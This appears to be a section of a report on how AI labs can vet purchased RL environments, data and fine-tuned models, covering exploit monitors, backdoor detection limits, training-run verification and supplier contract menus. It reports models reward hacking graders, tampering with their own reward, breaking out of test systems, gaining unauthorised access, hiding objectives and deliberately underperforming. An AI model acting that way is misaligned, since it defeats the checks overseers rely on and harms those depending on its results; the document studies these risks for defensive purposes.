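Three rounds of testing and repair brought those four benchmarks below 10 per cent, and two of them to zero. Most of the others had basic design faults that a small repair cannot fix, such as a grader running where the model could interfere with it. Even zero means only that BenchJack found no more flaws, since the reported experiments did not measure how many it misses. A lab that receives a supplier's test log should check that the tests took place after the last change to the environment.

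A second model can read the attempts and flag the suspicious ones. In Bercovich and colleagues' experiment, such a monitor caught 82 per cent of exploits at a setting that also flagged 5 per cent of honest attempts. It caught 62 per cent when the researchers rewrote the first model's reasoning to hide its intentions, and 44 per cent when they deleted the reasoning. If 50 of 1,000 full-mark attempts are exploits, a person checking the flagged attempts would read about 90 and find 41 exploits when the monitor sees the original reasoning, but would read about 70 and find 22 when it sees none. A lab should therefore ask for logs that include the reasoning. A supplier that tests with a closed model may not have it, because some developers show customers only a summary.

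Monitors did worse in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026), which tested them on 517 coding sessions that a model had written to make any cheating hard to spot. The best monitor scored 45 per cent when it judged sessions one at a time and 63 per cent when it could compare several. The paper calls this score a detection rate, but it is an average of F1 scores, which also fall when a monitor flags honest sessions, so it isn't the share of exploits caught. The improvement from comparing sessions is still good news for labs, because they usually have many attempts to compare.

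Network access is easier to control. The lab can run the environment inside its own sealed system, block every address not on the supplier's list and record any attempt to reach one. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains why this is better than relying on a supplier's settings. In incidents the company reported in July 2026, its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. An outside tester's misconfigured environment had left the internet open, and Anthropic had relied largely on that configuration to contain the models. It now asks outside testers to verify the settings before every test and to have the model try to escape under close supervision.

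### Anthropic's review of its training environments

In April 2026 Anthropic froze all changes to its production RL environments for about a month. It had been producing environments faster than its systems could vet them. During the freeze it flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments in use for problems that included reward hacking, broken tasks and configuration errors. Anthropic put them back only after fixing them. It also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms and that its checks had missed some flawed environments, so the true share was probably higher.

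Anthropic did not say whether outside suppliers had made any of these environments. It asked "environment owners" to test and fix the ones they had built, which suggests that its own staff made at least some of them. Barber and Denain repeat a report by The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments in a year, but that doesn't show that any of the flagged environments were purchased. The 10 per cent figure therefore can't be used to judge the quality of suppliers' work. It does suggest that even a lab with full access to its environments can use many flawed ones without noticing.

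Anthropic also tested how exploitable environments affect a model, in an experiment that Qi and colleagues published in August 2026. The company trained a model of its large Opus class on 80 real environments that monitoring or review had shown to be exploitable. In simulations, the model tended to break out of its test system and attack other simulated computers. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models behaved as badly. Labs normally mix exploitable environments with many sound ones, so the experiment shows what kind of harm to expect but not how much a few bad environments would cause.

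A lab that accepts an environment without testing it may not notice this harm in the finished model. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, the model that Qi and colleagues trained did no worse than an ordinary one on alignment tests that had nothing to do with hacking or grading. For example, it refused to help with a terrorist plot. But it would help with such things when the researchers told it they would grade its answer and made the grader clearly visible. In a separate assessment of its security incidents, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release audits "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present".

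### Testing a fine-tuned model

A lab can test a fine-tuned model by questioning it or by studying its weights. Marks and colleagues compared these approaches in 2025 by training a model to pursue a hidden objective and giving four teams three days to identify it. The three teams that had the weights and the training data succeeded, while the fourth team, which could only question the model, failed.

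A lab always has the weights of a model it gets back, but it has the training data only if the contractor hands it over. The exercise is a good argument for making the contractor do so. Even with the weights, auditors may fail. In another exercise in 2025, Taylor and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute gave a team five models, some of which deliberately underperformed in certain conditions, and the team could not reliably tell which. Both exercises used very few models, so neither gives a detection rate that a lab could put into a contract.

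In 2020 IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research body, began TrojAI, a much larger programme to find backdoors in trained models without access to the original training. One of the two main methods that *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes is weight analysis, which looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It is quick and works best on small models when the tester has other models for comparison. In large models the traces of a backdoor become too faint to stand out.

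Trigger inversion works backwards to find the input that sets off the planted behaviour. It was arguably the most successful method in the programme's competitions, especially as the models grew larger, but it needs far more computing power. Both methods work poorly on today's large language models. Reese and colleagues write that the number of possible inputs and subtler triggers, such as abstract ideas, have made traditional detection methods obsolete. They also found that methods developed for images often fail on language, and that nobody can yet remove a known backdoor and be sure the model is clean.

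A positive test does not prove sabotage either. The programme found that models can develop similar weaknesses without tampering. For example, a model trained on photographs of cows in fields may learn to rely on the grass, which an attacker could exploit. An honest contractor could therefore return a model that appears to contain a planted backdoor. If the lab supplied the starting model, it can compare the weights before and after the contractor's work to see where they changed, but this doesn't show what the changes do.

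### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved in 2022 that a dishonest trainer can plant some backdoors that no efficient test will detect, so better testing cannot solve the whole problem. An efficient test is one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

Suppose a tester receives a model and must decide whether it has a backdoor. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test,

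|P(test flags the backdoored model) − P(test flags the honest model)| ≤ ε

where ε is so small that it makes no practical difference. A test that flags 5 per cent of honest models would then flag about 5 per cent of backdoored ones, so its result would tell the lab nothing.

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a dishonest trainer can add such a backdoor to any classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) when the tester can only question the model. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist, as most cryptographers believe. When the tester can also see the weights, their proof covers only certain simple kinds of model, and it assumes that a mathematical problem related to those used in modern cryptography is too hard to solve in a reasonable time.

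The proof about visible weights does not cover the large language models that labs train. Neither proof shows that real saboteurs' backdoors are undetectable, because many saboteurs may use cruder methods that tests find. Still, a contractor cannot honestly promise that a model has no backdoor, and a lab should not conclude from a clean test that it has none.

### Records of the training run

The lab can instead check how the contractor trained the model. One option is a signed log that lists each step of the training run and the hashes of the files used. Like a hash check on delivery, the signature rules out later changes but does not show that the entries were true.

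Hardware attestation relies less on the contractor's word. A chip with a built-in secret key signs a statement of which program it ran and on which files. The lab still has to trust the chip's manufacturer and assume that nobody has tampered with the chip. It also needs to know that the model it received came from that run.

A third option, proof of training, lets the lab repeat part of the work. In a version Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed in 2023, the trainer saves copies of the model during the run and hands them over with the data and settings. The checker repeats randomly chosen stretches of the run, from one saved copy to the next, and compares the results. The results rarely match exactly, because chips can round numbers slightly differently from one run to the next, so the checker has to allow for small differences. A dishonest contractor might be able to hide a small change among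 them.

The amount of computation needed depends on how much of the run the lab repeats. Suppose the contractor divides the run into 100 equal stretches and the lab repeats ten of them, chosen at random, using a tenth of the original computation. If the contractor used undeclared data in 20 stretches, the lab has about a 90 per cent chance of repeating at least one of them. If the contractor used such data in only one stretch, the chance is 10 per cent. As with poisoned records, a random check will probably catch widespread cheating but miss a single small change.

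All these records can show what the contractor ran, but not that the input was harmless. A contractor could prove that it trained the model on a certain dataset without knowing that the dataset contained 250 poisoned documents. The records are most useful for checking the statements about the base model and the fine-tuning data. The lab should also choose the random numbers used in training, because Goldwasser and colleagues showed that a dishonest trainer can hide a backdoor by tampering only with those numbers.

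A simpler solution is for the contractor to give the lab its data and training program so that the lab can train the model itself. The lab then knows exactly how the model was trained and only has to check the data and the program. Contractors that treat their training methods as trade secrets might refuse or ask for more money.

### Checks for each statement

A lab can penalize a supplier for a defect only if it finds the defect and can show where it came from. The tracing probability, d, is the chance that the lab does both when a defect is present. If a lab finds 40 per cent of one kind of defect and can show the source of half of those, d is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. The lab can raise d with little effort by keeping each supplier's files separate and recording a hash of every file on delivery. Tracing is harder when the model has learned an unwanted behaviour that could have come from any of several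 suppliers.

The table gives a check for each of the twelve statements in the disclosure schedule. The last two rows cover defects that an honest supplier cannot rule out, so the schedule does not require a promise about them. "Measured" figures come from the studies above and apply to public benchmarks, so a lab's own results could differ. "Calculated" figures follow from the stated assumptions. "Judgement" marks a rough estimate that no study has tested.

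| Statement | Check | Chance of detection | Cost to the lab | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sources | Ask for proof of origin for 300 random records | 95% if 1% of records are misdescribed and the proof is genuine | About $6,000 | Chance calculated; cost judgement |
| Consent | Ask for the licence or consent form for 300 random records | 95% if 1% have none; low if the supplier forges forms | About $6,000 | First chance calculated; rest judgement |
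| Subcontractors | Compare the list with invoices, or arrange a site audit | Low without access to the supplier's accounts | $5,000 to $50,000 | Judgement |
| Workers' use of AI | Have experts review 300 items and the logs of how workers wrote them | Moderate with logs; low without | $5,000 to $20,000 | Judgement |
| Synthetic data | Ask for the generation logs and compare samples with the named model's output | Low if the supplier hides the logs | $1,000 to $10,000 | Judgement |
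| Test overlap | Search the whole dataset for the test questions | High for exact copies; low for reworded ones | Under $1,000 | Judgement |
| Ways to cheat the grader | Tell a model to cheat and have a monitor read the attempts | Exploits found in 18% of tasks, number missed unknown; monitor catches 82% of exploits with reasoning and 44% without | $20 to $500 a task | Chances measured; cost judgement |
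| Network access | Run the environment in a sealed system and record outgoing traffic | High | Under $500 an environment | Judgement |
| Base model | Compare the returned weights with the named starting model | High if the lab has the starting model | Under $1,000 | Judgement |
| Fine-tuning data | Repeat 10 of 100 stretches of the training run | 90% if 20 stretches used undeclared data; 10% if one did | A tenth of the original computing cost | Calculated |
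| Other customers | Have an independent reviewer read the supplier's sales records | Moderate for recorded sales; low for secret ones | $5,000 to $50,000 | Judgement |
| Past incidents | Search news, court records and published breach notices | High for public incidents; low for others | Under $2,000 | Judgement |
| No promise: poisoned records | Read 1,000 of 1,000,000 records, 250 of them poisoned | 22% with a perfect reader; 2.5% if the reader recognises one in ten | About $2,000 | Chance calculated; cost judgement |
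| No promise: backdoor in a model | Have specialists question the model and study its weights | Unknown for large language models | $50,000 or more | Cost judgement |

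## Contract menus that lead suppliers to reveal their risk

Tests miss many defects, so it would help a lab if risky suppliers identified themselves. A well-designed contract menu gives safe and risky suppliers reason to choose different contracts, so their choices reveal their risk. There is no public evidence that any AI lab offers its suppliers such a menu, although most of these contracts are private. The theory comes mainly from insurance and manufacturing, and the example below uses invented figures.

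### Two suppliers and two contracts

Suppose a lab wants to buy a set of RL environments, and two kinds of supplier can make it. A safe supplier reviews its work thoroughly and spends $1.0 million in total, and its set has a 5 per cent chance of containing a serious defect. A risky supplier skips the review and spends only $0.4 million, but its set has a 30 per cent chance of containing a serious defect. Only the supplier knows which kind it is.

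The lab offers both suppliers the same two contracts. Contract A pays a high price but includes a clawback, under which the supplier must repay W if the lab traces a defect to it. Contract B pays less and has no clawback. A supplier that chooses contract B signs a statement that it skipped the review, and the lab then repairs the component before training on it.

The formulas below are in millions of dollars. P_A and P_B are the prices of the two contracts, and d is the tracing probability. Under contract A, a safe supplier pays back an average of 0.05dW and a risky supplier 0.30dW.

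The safe supplier will sign contract A only if it does at least as well as it would by walking away. This is its participation constraint:

P_A − 0.05dW − 1.0 ≥ 0

The lowest price that satisfies it is P_A = 1.0 + 0.05dW.

The risky supplier must do at least as well with contract B as it would by posing as safe and signing contract A. This is its incentive constraint:

P_B − 0.4 ≥ P_A − 0.30dW − 0.4

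The supplier's cost of 0.4 is on both sides and cancels out. With contract A at its lowest price, the constraint becomes

P_B ≥ 1.0 − 0.25dW

The safe supplier must also have no reason to prefer contract B, so B can pay no more than $1.0 million. The risky supplier must not lose money on B, so B must pay at least $0.4 million.

Suppose the lab traces half of all defects (d = 0.5) and sets the clawback at $2 million. Contract A then pays $1.05 million and contract B pays $0.75 million. The table shows each supplier's average profit in millions of dollars.

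| Supplier | Contract A | Contract B |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1.05 − 0.05 − 1.00 = 0 | 0.75 − 1.00 = −0.25 |
| Risky | 1.05 − 0.30 − 0.40 = 0.35 | 0.75 − 0.40 = 0.35 |

The risky supplier earns the same from either contract, so in practice the lab would pay slightly more than $0.75 million for contract B so that the supplier chooses it. The supplier's profit of $0.35 million is its information rent. The lab has to allow this profit because the supplier could earn the same amount by lying.

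The clawback separates the two suppliers because it costs the risky one six times as much. Contract A pays $300,000 more than contract B, but a safe supplier loses an average of $50,000 to the clawback and a risky supplier loses an average of $300,000, so only the safe supplier gains by choosing A. A charge that was the same for both, such as a registration fee, would not separate them however large it was. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) makes the same point about AI agents that advertise their skills to possible clients. A client can send an agent a test task whose answer the client already knows, which works because passing is harder for an agent that lacks the skill.

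A larger clawback also leaves the risky supplier with less rent. The rent is 0.6 − 0.25dW, so it is zero when dW reaches 2.4. With d at 0.5, eliminating the rent requires a clawback of $4.8 million, which the lab might never collect from a small firm.

### What the lab gains

In this example, a working component is worth $1.5 million to the lab, an unrepaired defect does $5 million of harm, and repair costs $0.3 million and always works. A safe supplier's component does an average of $0.25 million of harm, less than the cost of repair, so the lab uses it without repair. The lab gains an average of 1.5 − 1.05 + 0.05 − 0.25 = $0.25 million, where 0.05 is the average clawback. From a risky supplier with contract B, it gains 1.5 − 0.75 − 0.3 = $0.45 million.

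The next table compares the menu with simpler policies, again in millions of dollars.

| Policy | Gain from a safe supplier | Gain from a risky supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Pay everyone 1.0, repair nothing | 0.25 | −1.00 |
| Pay everyone 1.0, repair everything | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Offer the menu | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Pay only 0.4, repair everything | No sale | 0.80 |
| Know each supplier's kind | 0.25 | 0.80 |

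Whatever the mix of suppliers, the menu is at least as good as paying everyone $1.0 million, but it doesn't always beat a flat offer of $0.4 million. Safe suppliers would refuse that offer, but the lab would pay no rent to the risky ones. If 80 per cent of suppliers are safe, the menu brings in $0.29 million on average and the flat offer $0.16 million. The flat offer does better once the safe share falls below about 58 per cent, provided the lab can do without the component when the supplier is safe.

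These gains depend heavily on the repair. The lab earns more from the risky supplier than from the safe one only because it can spend $0.3 million to prevent an average of $1.5 million in harm. If repair missed 30 per cent of defects, the remaining harm would average $0.45 million and eliminate the gain from contract B. This is a realistic worry because BenchJack still found many exploits in repaired benchmarks.

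### Why a safe supplier might stop reviewing

The menu separates suppliers that are already safe from those that are already risky, but it also gives a safe supplier a good reason to drop its review and become risky, if it can. The safe supplier only covers its costs, while the risky one makes a profit of $0.35 million.

Raising the price of contract A doesn't solve this, because a supplier that skips the review and signs contract A also collects the higher price. Skipping the review saves $0.6 million and adds 0.25dW to the average clawback, which is only $0.25 million in the example. The review becomes worthwhile for the supplier when dW reaches 2.4, which is also when the rent disappears. A lab that can't impose such a large clawback could offer contract A only to suppliers that can show records of their review.

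Repeat business gives a risky supplier another reason to hide its risk. Once the supplier chooses contract B, the lab knows that the supplier's cost is $0.4 million and may offer no more than that next time. Suppose the supplier expects three orders. It would earn $0.35 million on the first order and nothing on the other two if it admitted its risk at the start, but an average of $1.05 million over all three if it signed contract A every time. Economists call this the ratchet effect. The lab can avoid it by promising to offer the same menu on later orders, if the supplier believes the promise.

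### A menu for unreliable manufacturers

Manufacturers face a similar problem with suppliers that may fail to deliver. *Supply Disruptions, Asymmetric Information and a Backup Production Option* (Yang, Aydin and colleagues, 2007) derives the best contract menu for such a manufacturer. It opens with a 2007 recall of more than 60 million cans and pouches of pet food made by Menu Foods, a Canadian company. Its American supplier had outsourced the contaminated wheat gluten to a Chinese firm without Menu Foods' knowledge.

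In their model, a supplier is either more or less reliable, and only the supplier knows which. Each contract sets an upfront payment, a quantity and a penalty for each item the supplier fails to deliver. If normal production fails, the supplier can pay the penalty or use backup production, which always works but costs more. It uses the backup only when that is cheaper than the penalty, so the manufacturer can control the choice by setting the penalty.

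Some invented figures show how the best menu works. Normal production costs either supplier $36 an item. It succeeds 90 per cent of the time for the reliable supplier and 60 per cent for the unreliable one. Backup production costs another $90, and the manufacturer earns $100 from each item it receives. If the manufacturer knew each supplier's reliability, it would have both use the backup whenever normal production failed. It would pay only their average costs, which are $45 for the reliable supplier and $72 for the unreliable one. If it doesn't know, the reliable supplier can accept the $72 contract and keep the extra $27.

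The manufacturer can reduce this rent by making the unreliable supplier's contract less attractive. Suppose that contract pays $60 upfront and sets a penalty of $60, so the supplier pays the penalty instead of using the $90 backup. The unreliable supplier breaks even. The reliable one could earn only $18 by taking this contract, so its rent falls from $27 to $18. But the manufacturer and the unreliable supplier together lose an average of $4 in profit per item, because they give up $100 sales that the backup would have made possible. If half the suppliers are reliable, the manufacturer's average loss from not knowing which ones are reliable falls from $13.50 to $11.

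The unreliable supplier may therefore lose its backup role, even though it needs a backup more often, or even lose its orders entirely. If 80 per cent of suppliers are reliable, the manufacturer does best by ordering only from them. The manufacturer gives up $28 of profit on each item it could have bought from an unreliable supplier, an average loss of $5.60 per item across all suppliers, but pays no rent.

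Knowing how reliable each supplier is can also become more valuable when suppliers become more reliable. Suppose both kinds of supplier become 5 percentage points more reliable. Turning away the less reliable one now costs the manufacturer $32.50 instead of $28, because that supplier has become a better source. The average loss from not knowing each supplier's reliability rises from $5.60 to $6.50.

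The supplier that can profit by posing as the other earns the rent. In Yang and colleagues' model, this is the reliable supplier, whose lower cost per successful item lets it profit from a contract priced for a weaker firm. In the lab's example, it is the risky supplier, which has the lower cost because it skips the review and can therefore profit from a contract priced for careful work.

The basic choice between paying rent and giving up useful trade should carry over to AI. With the flat offer of $0.4 million, for example, the lab avoids the rent but loses its safe suppliers. The paper also finds that information about a supplier is less valuable to a manufacturer with a cheap backup of its own, and the same should hold for a lab that can repair components cheaply. If repair cost $0.1 million instead of $0.3 million, the lab would repair every component, because even a safe supplier's component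 carries $0.25 million of average harm. A supplier's admission would then only help the lab negotiate a lower price.

The largest difference is that a manufacturer can count missing deliveries, so its tracing probability is effectively 1, while a lab may never notice a defect. If the lab's tracing probability were also 1, the same $2 million clawback would cut the risky supplier's rent from $350,000 to $100,000.

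### More than two kinds of supplier

Real suppliers have many different levels of risk. A supplier that puts its chance of a defect at p will choose contract A if P_A − pdW is greater than P_B, or in other words if

p < (P_A − P_B) / (dW)

With the example's figures, the cutoff is 30 per cent. A supplier with a 20 per cent chance of a defect would also choose contract A, and the lab would lose an average of $0.35 million by using the supplier's component unrepaired. The lab could lower the cutoff to 20 per cent by raising contract B's payment to $0.85 million, but it would then pay every risky supplier another $100,000.

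Ideally, the lab would want every supplier whose risk is above 6 per cent to admit it, because above that level the average harm exceeds the cost of repair. To get those admissions, the lab would have to pay $0.99 million for contract B, almost as much as for contract A. So it must either leave some risks undeclared or pay nearly full price for careless work.

Yang and colleagues expect that extra supplier types would complicate their analysis without changing its main findings, but they did not prove this. *Optimal Insurance Menu Design under the Expected-Value Premium Principle* (Han and Li, 2026) covers a continuous range of risks in insurance, where the insurer cannot see how risky its customers are. In the best menu, customers with higher risk pay a lower loading, the part of the premium above average claims. This leads them to choose the higher cover meant for them, which reveals their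 risk. The insurer gives up some profit on its riskiest customers to learn who they are, much as the lab does with contract B.

### Beliefs, attitudes to risk and several risks at once

A supplier's choice depends on what it believes about its own defects. *Instance-Adaptive Hypothesis Tests with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) describes menus as a way to learn people's private beliefs. Suppose a careless supplier skips the review but sincerely believes its chance of a defect is 5 per cent. It expects to earn $0.60 million from contract A and $0.35 million from contract B, so it signs A. If the true chance is 30 per cent, the lab loses $0.75 million on average. The lab could reduce this problem by testing a sample of the supplier's work and sharing the results before the supplier chooses. That wouldn't help with a saboteur, who knows about the defect and will sign A anyway.

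The lab may not know the probabilities either. It can leave a margin for error by paying more for contract B. At $0.85 million, for instance, the menu still works if the risky supplier's chance of a defect is 20 per cent instead of 30. But a lab with only a vague idea of the risks may struggle to design a menu. It could plan for a set of plausible probabilities, for example by preparing for the worst of them. Han and Li note that insurance models of this kind usually lead to a single contract, which cannot reveal what customers know.

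Many firms also dislike large, uncertain losses. A safe supplier has a 2.5 per cent chance of paying the $2 million clawback, and a risky one has a 15 per cent chance. The customers in Han and Li's model value an uncertain sum at its average minus γ/2 times its variance, where a higher γ means a stronger dislike of risk. If both suppliers value uncertain sums this way, with γ = 0.5 and amounts in millions of dollars, the uncertainty costs the safe one a further $24,000 and the risky one a further $128,000. This shared dislike of risk helps the menu, because although the lab has to raise contract A to about $1.07 million, it can cut contract B to about $0.65 million.

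The menu works less well if careful firms are more averse to financial risk than reckless ones, which seems plausible. If only the safe supplier dislikes risk, both prices have to rise by $24,000. A very cautious firm might refuse contract A at any price the lab is willing to pay, in which case the lab would lose some of the best suppliers while reckless firms continued to sign.

Designing a menu is even harder when suppliers differ in several risks at once. A vendor may test its graders well but keep poor records of consent, for example. If a supplier could be either safe or risky on each of the twelve statements in the disclosure schedule, there would be 4,096 possible kinds of supplier. Yang and colleagues point out that economists have solved problems with several hidden traits only in a few special cases. Huang and colleagues face a similar difficulty in their theory of data sales, where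 the seller tries to learn about the buyer. They find conditions under which the seller does best with a single posted price, even though buyers can differ in many ways.

A lab could try a simpler design by offering one contract with a separate clawback for each major risk, and letting the supplier remove any clawback by admitting that risk and accepting a fixed price cut. A supplier would admit a risk if it expected the clawback to cost more than the price cut. Because this design prices each risk separately, the prices would be wrong if the risks were linked. For instance, a supplier that skips one review to save money may leave both faulty graders and unlicensed text in its product.

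### Simple contracts and real people

Even a well-designed menu may earn a buyer little more than a single contract would. In Yang and colleagues' model, the manufacturer gains from offering two contracts rather than one only when the supplier's backup production is moderately expensive. *Guarding against Disruption Risk by Contracting under Information Asymmetry* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2020) studies suppliers that can pay to become more reliable. It finds that, under certain conditions, the manufacturer does better with a plain wholesale price than with a menu when improvement is expensive or the suppliers' initial reliability differs widely. Both could be true of AI suppliers, since thorough review is expensive and some firms barely do any.

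A short menu may also capture most of the benefit of a long one. In 2003 the economist William Rogerson modeled a buyer that doesn't know how easily its supplier can cut costs. He compared the best possible menu, which can contain many contracts, with a choice between a fixed price and reimbursement of the supplier's costs. Under particular assumptions about effort and the spread of supplier types, the two-contract menu achieved at least three quarters of the best menu's gain. Because his model deals with hidden costs rather than hidden dangers, a lab can't assume the same fraction applies to its suppliers.

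Some evidence suggests that people use menus roughly as the theory predicts. *Do Sellers Offer Menus of Contracts to Separate Buyer Types?* (Hoppe and Schmitz, 2013) reports a laboratory experiment with 954 students at the University of Cologne. In one part, sellers could offer a large product, a small product or both to a buyer whose tastes they did not know. Half the buyers valued the large product at 100 units of play money and the small one at 40. The other half valued them at 40 and 30. In theory, the seller should charge 90 for the large product and 30 for the small one. A buyer with high values would gain 10 from the small product at that price, so the large one must be priced to give that buyer the same gain.

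Most sellers offered a menu that gave each kind of buyer a reason to choose the product intended for them. High-value buyers typically bought the large product, and low-value buyers most often bought the small one. But prices were lower on average than the theory predicts, and some buyers still refused to buy. Sellers charged more when they knew the buyer was a computer programmed to maximise its profit, so they seem to have understood that people may turn down an offer that leaves them very little.

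This matters for contract A, which leaves the safe supplier no profit. A lab would probably have to pay more to get safe suppliers to sign. If it added $50,000 to contract A, it would have to add the same amount to contract B, or risky suppliers would switch to A.

### Paying for accuracy instead of disclosure

Some contracts for machine-learning work pay for the quality of the result without requiring the supplier to report risk. *Delegating Data Collection in Decentralized Machine Learning* (Ananthakrishnan, Bates and colleagues, 2023) studies a buyer that hires an agent to collect data and train a classifier. The buyer cannot see how much data the agent collects, and may not know how accurate a classifier could be. It pays the agent in proportion to the classifier's accuracy on a private test.

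Suppose a classifier is worth $400,000 multiplied by its accuracy to the buyer, and each training sample costs the agent $10. With n samples, the classifier's accuracy is 0.95 − 100/n. A buyer that could see everything would ask for 2,000 samples, pay the agent's cost of $20,000, get 90 per cent accuracy and gain $340,000. A buyer that sees only the test result could pay $100,000 multiplied by the accuracy. The agent would then collect 1,000 samples and reach 85 per cent accuracy, and the buyer would pay $85,000 and gain $255,000, which is 75 per cent of the ideal gain. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that, if accuracy follows a formula of this type and the buyer knows the best achievable accuracy, the right rate of pay always secures at least 63 per cent of the ideal gain. A test with a single example is enough, because the agent responds only to its average pay.

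This contract gives a vendor a reason to collect more data, but none to disclose a missing licence or a backdoor that doesn't affect the test. If the vendor obtained the test answers, it could earn more by training on them. Suppliers can also exploit cruder measures. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (2026) describes a contract that relies heavily on the length of a model's answers, so a provider can satisfy it by tuning the model to write more.

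*Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (2026) considers a related problem, in which providers of a continuing AI service save money by secretly sending some requests to cheaper models. The customer can't tell whether a poor answer comes from bad luck or a deliberate switch, so the paper studies contracts in which the customer measures quality at every step and may leave at any time. Such contracts could help a lab that uses a vendor's service every day, but only with faults that show up in the measurements.

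*Buying Data of Unknown Quality* (Hu, Wainwright and Bates, 2026) comes closer to disclosure because its sellers must state both a price and the quality of their data, meaning how little random noise it contains. The buyer multiplies each seller's price per sample by its stated noise level and buys from the seller with the lowest score. The buyer pays the winner enough to match the runner-up's score, and buys fewer samples if the stated noise is low.

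For example, suppose one seller's data has a noise level of 4 and costs $1 a sample to produce, while its rival's has a noise level of 2 and costs $3. If both tell the truth and bid their costs, their scores are 4 and 6. The first seller wins and receives 6/4 = $1.50 a sample. If the buyer needs 4,000 samples at that noise level, the seller receives $6,000 and spends $4,000. If the seller instead falsely claims a noise level of 2, the buyer orders only 2,000 samples at $3 each. The seller still receives $6,000 but spends only $2,000, so its profit doubles from $2,000 to $4,000.

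To discourage this, the buyer estimates the noise from the delivered data and pays nothing if the estimate is clearly worse than the claim. The test has to be lenient, because an honest seller could otherwise fail through bad luck. Hu and colleagues show that sellers do nearly as well as possible by reporting almost truthfully, and that these reports get closer to the truth as the order grows. In one of their simulations, buyers want several independent human labels for each image. The buyers can easily count the labels, but a seller may have reused some or hired people whose judgements are too similar.

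This method works only for properties that the buyer can estimate more and more accurately from the data itself. That includes noise, but not consent or a backdoor whose trigger never appears in the buyer's tests. A lab could refuse to pay for data that is clearly noisier than the vendor claimed, and use the choice between contracts A and B for defects that may come to light only after training.

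## What happens when a false statement is unlikely to be caught

The example has so far assumed that the lab traces half of all defects to the supplier responsible. That is optimistic for a backdoor or a forged consent form, which most tests miss. Suppose the lab traces only one defect in 50 (d = 0.02) and leaves the clawback at $2 million. The contract menu can still separate the two suppliers, but the lab has to pay almost as much for careless work as for careful work.

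### The price of an admission

A risky supplier that falsely signs contract A now expects to pay back 0.30 × 0.02 × $2 million = $12,000. Contract B must therefore pay at least $0.99 million, up from $0.75 million, for the supplier to admit the risk, and the risky supplier's rent rises from $0.35 million to $0.59 million. The table shows how these figures, in millions of dollars, change with d. The first three columns of prices and profits assume the $2 million clawback, and the last column gives the clawback that would eliminate the rent.

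| Tracing probability (d) | Contract A pays | Contract B pays | Risky supplier's rent | Clawback that eliminates the rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 2.4 |
| 0.5 | 1.05 | 0.75 | 0.35 | 4.8 |
| 0.2 | 1.02 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 12 |
| 0.1 | 1.01 | 0.95 | 0.55 | 24 |
| 0.02 | 1.002 | 0.99 | 0.59 | 120 |

At d = 0.02, the lab gains $0.25 million from a safe supplier and $0.21 million from a risky one. It could gain $0.20 million from either by paying everyone $1.0 million and repairing everything, so the menu is hardly worth designing.

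The menu is also easy to get wrong. Contract B has to pay at least $0.99 million to attract the risky supplier and at most $1.0 million to keep the safe one from choosing it. That leaves a range of $10,000, compared with $250,000 when the lab traces half of all defects. A lab would have to know its suppliers' costs to within about 1 per cent, which seems unlikely in such a young industry.

### How large the clawback would have to be

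Instead of paying for admissions, the lab could offer the risky supplier only its cost of $0.4 million and rely on the clawback to make lying unprofitable. A lie stops paying at the point where the risky supplier's rent disappears, which is when dW reaches 2.4:

W ≥ 0.6 / (0.25d) = 2.4 / d

At d = 0.02 the clawback must therefore be $120 million.

*Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) proves a general version of this rule for a different market. A company insuring an AI agent tells the insurer which model the agent runs on, but it may name a reliable model and run a worse one. The smallest penalty that deters a lie is the gain from the lie divided by the chance of detecting it. In the lab's example, with a clawback of $120 million, contract A pays $1.12 million, so a lie gains $0.72 million. The chance of repayment is 0.30 × 0.02 = 0.006, or 0.6 per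 cent, so the smallest clawback that deters the lie is $0.72 million divided by 0.006, which is $120 million.

By this rule, a small lie can be harder to deter than a big one. Deterring a lie worth $1 million that the lab would detect half the time takes a penalty of $2 million, whereas deterring a lie worth $50,000 with a detection chance of one in 1,000 takes $50 million. If the lab can never detect a lie, no finite penalty will deter it. Chen sees three options in that case: improve the checks, stop offering terms that reward the false statement, or accept that some firms will lie.

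The buyer can also check less often if it sets a larger penalty. *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification* (2026) describes two extremes: verifying everyone, or verifying very few and threatening a huge penalty. But an honest firm never pays the penalty in Chen's model, while a safe supplier can in the lab's example. Its component has a 5 per cent chance of a defect despite the review, so the supplier has a one in 1,000 chance of owing $120 million.

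Firms that dislike risk are easier to deter. If both suppliers are as risk-averse as in the earlier calculation with γ = 0.5, a clawback of about $20 million is enough to deter them at d = 0.02. That is far less than $120 million, but still more than many suppliers could pay.

### Suppliers that cannot pay

An environment firm with three customers that each pay $1 million a quarter takes in $12 million a year, so a $120 million clawback would equal ten years of its revenue. Mercor, a large vendor, had roughly $205 million left from the first half of 2026 after paying its contractors but before its other costs. It could perhaps survive one such clawback, but it would be unlikely to agree to the term for a $1 million order.

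Economists say a firm has limited liability when it can't lose more than it owns. If a firm owns $3 million, it treats a $120 million clawback as a $3 million one. To deter it, the lab would have to trace 80 per cent of defects, because 80 per cent of $3 million is the $2.4 million the firm stands to gain. If it owns less than $2.4 million, it has too little to lose even if the lab traces every defect.

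Limited liability also makes firms with little money look cheaper. A safe supplier that could pay $120 million needs $1.12 million to sign contract A. A safe supplier with $3 million needs only $1.003 million, because it cannot lose more than it has. If the lab accepts the lowest bid, it will tend to choose firms that have little to lose by lying.

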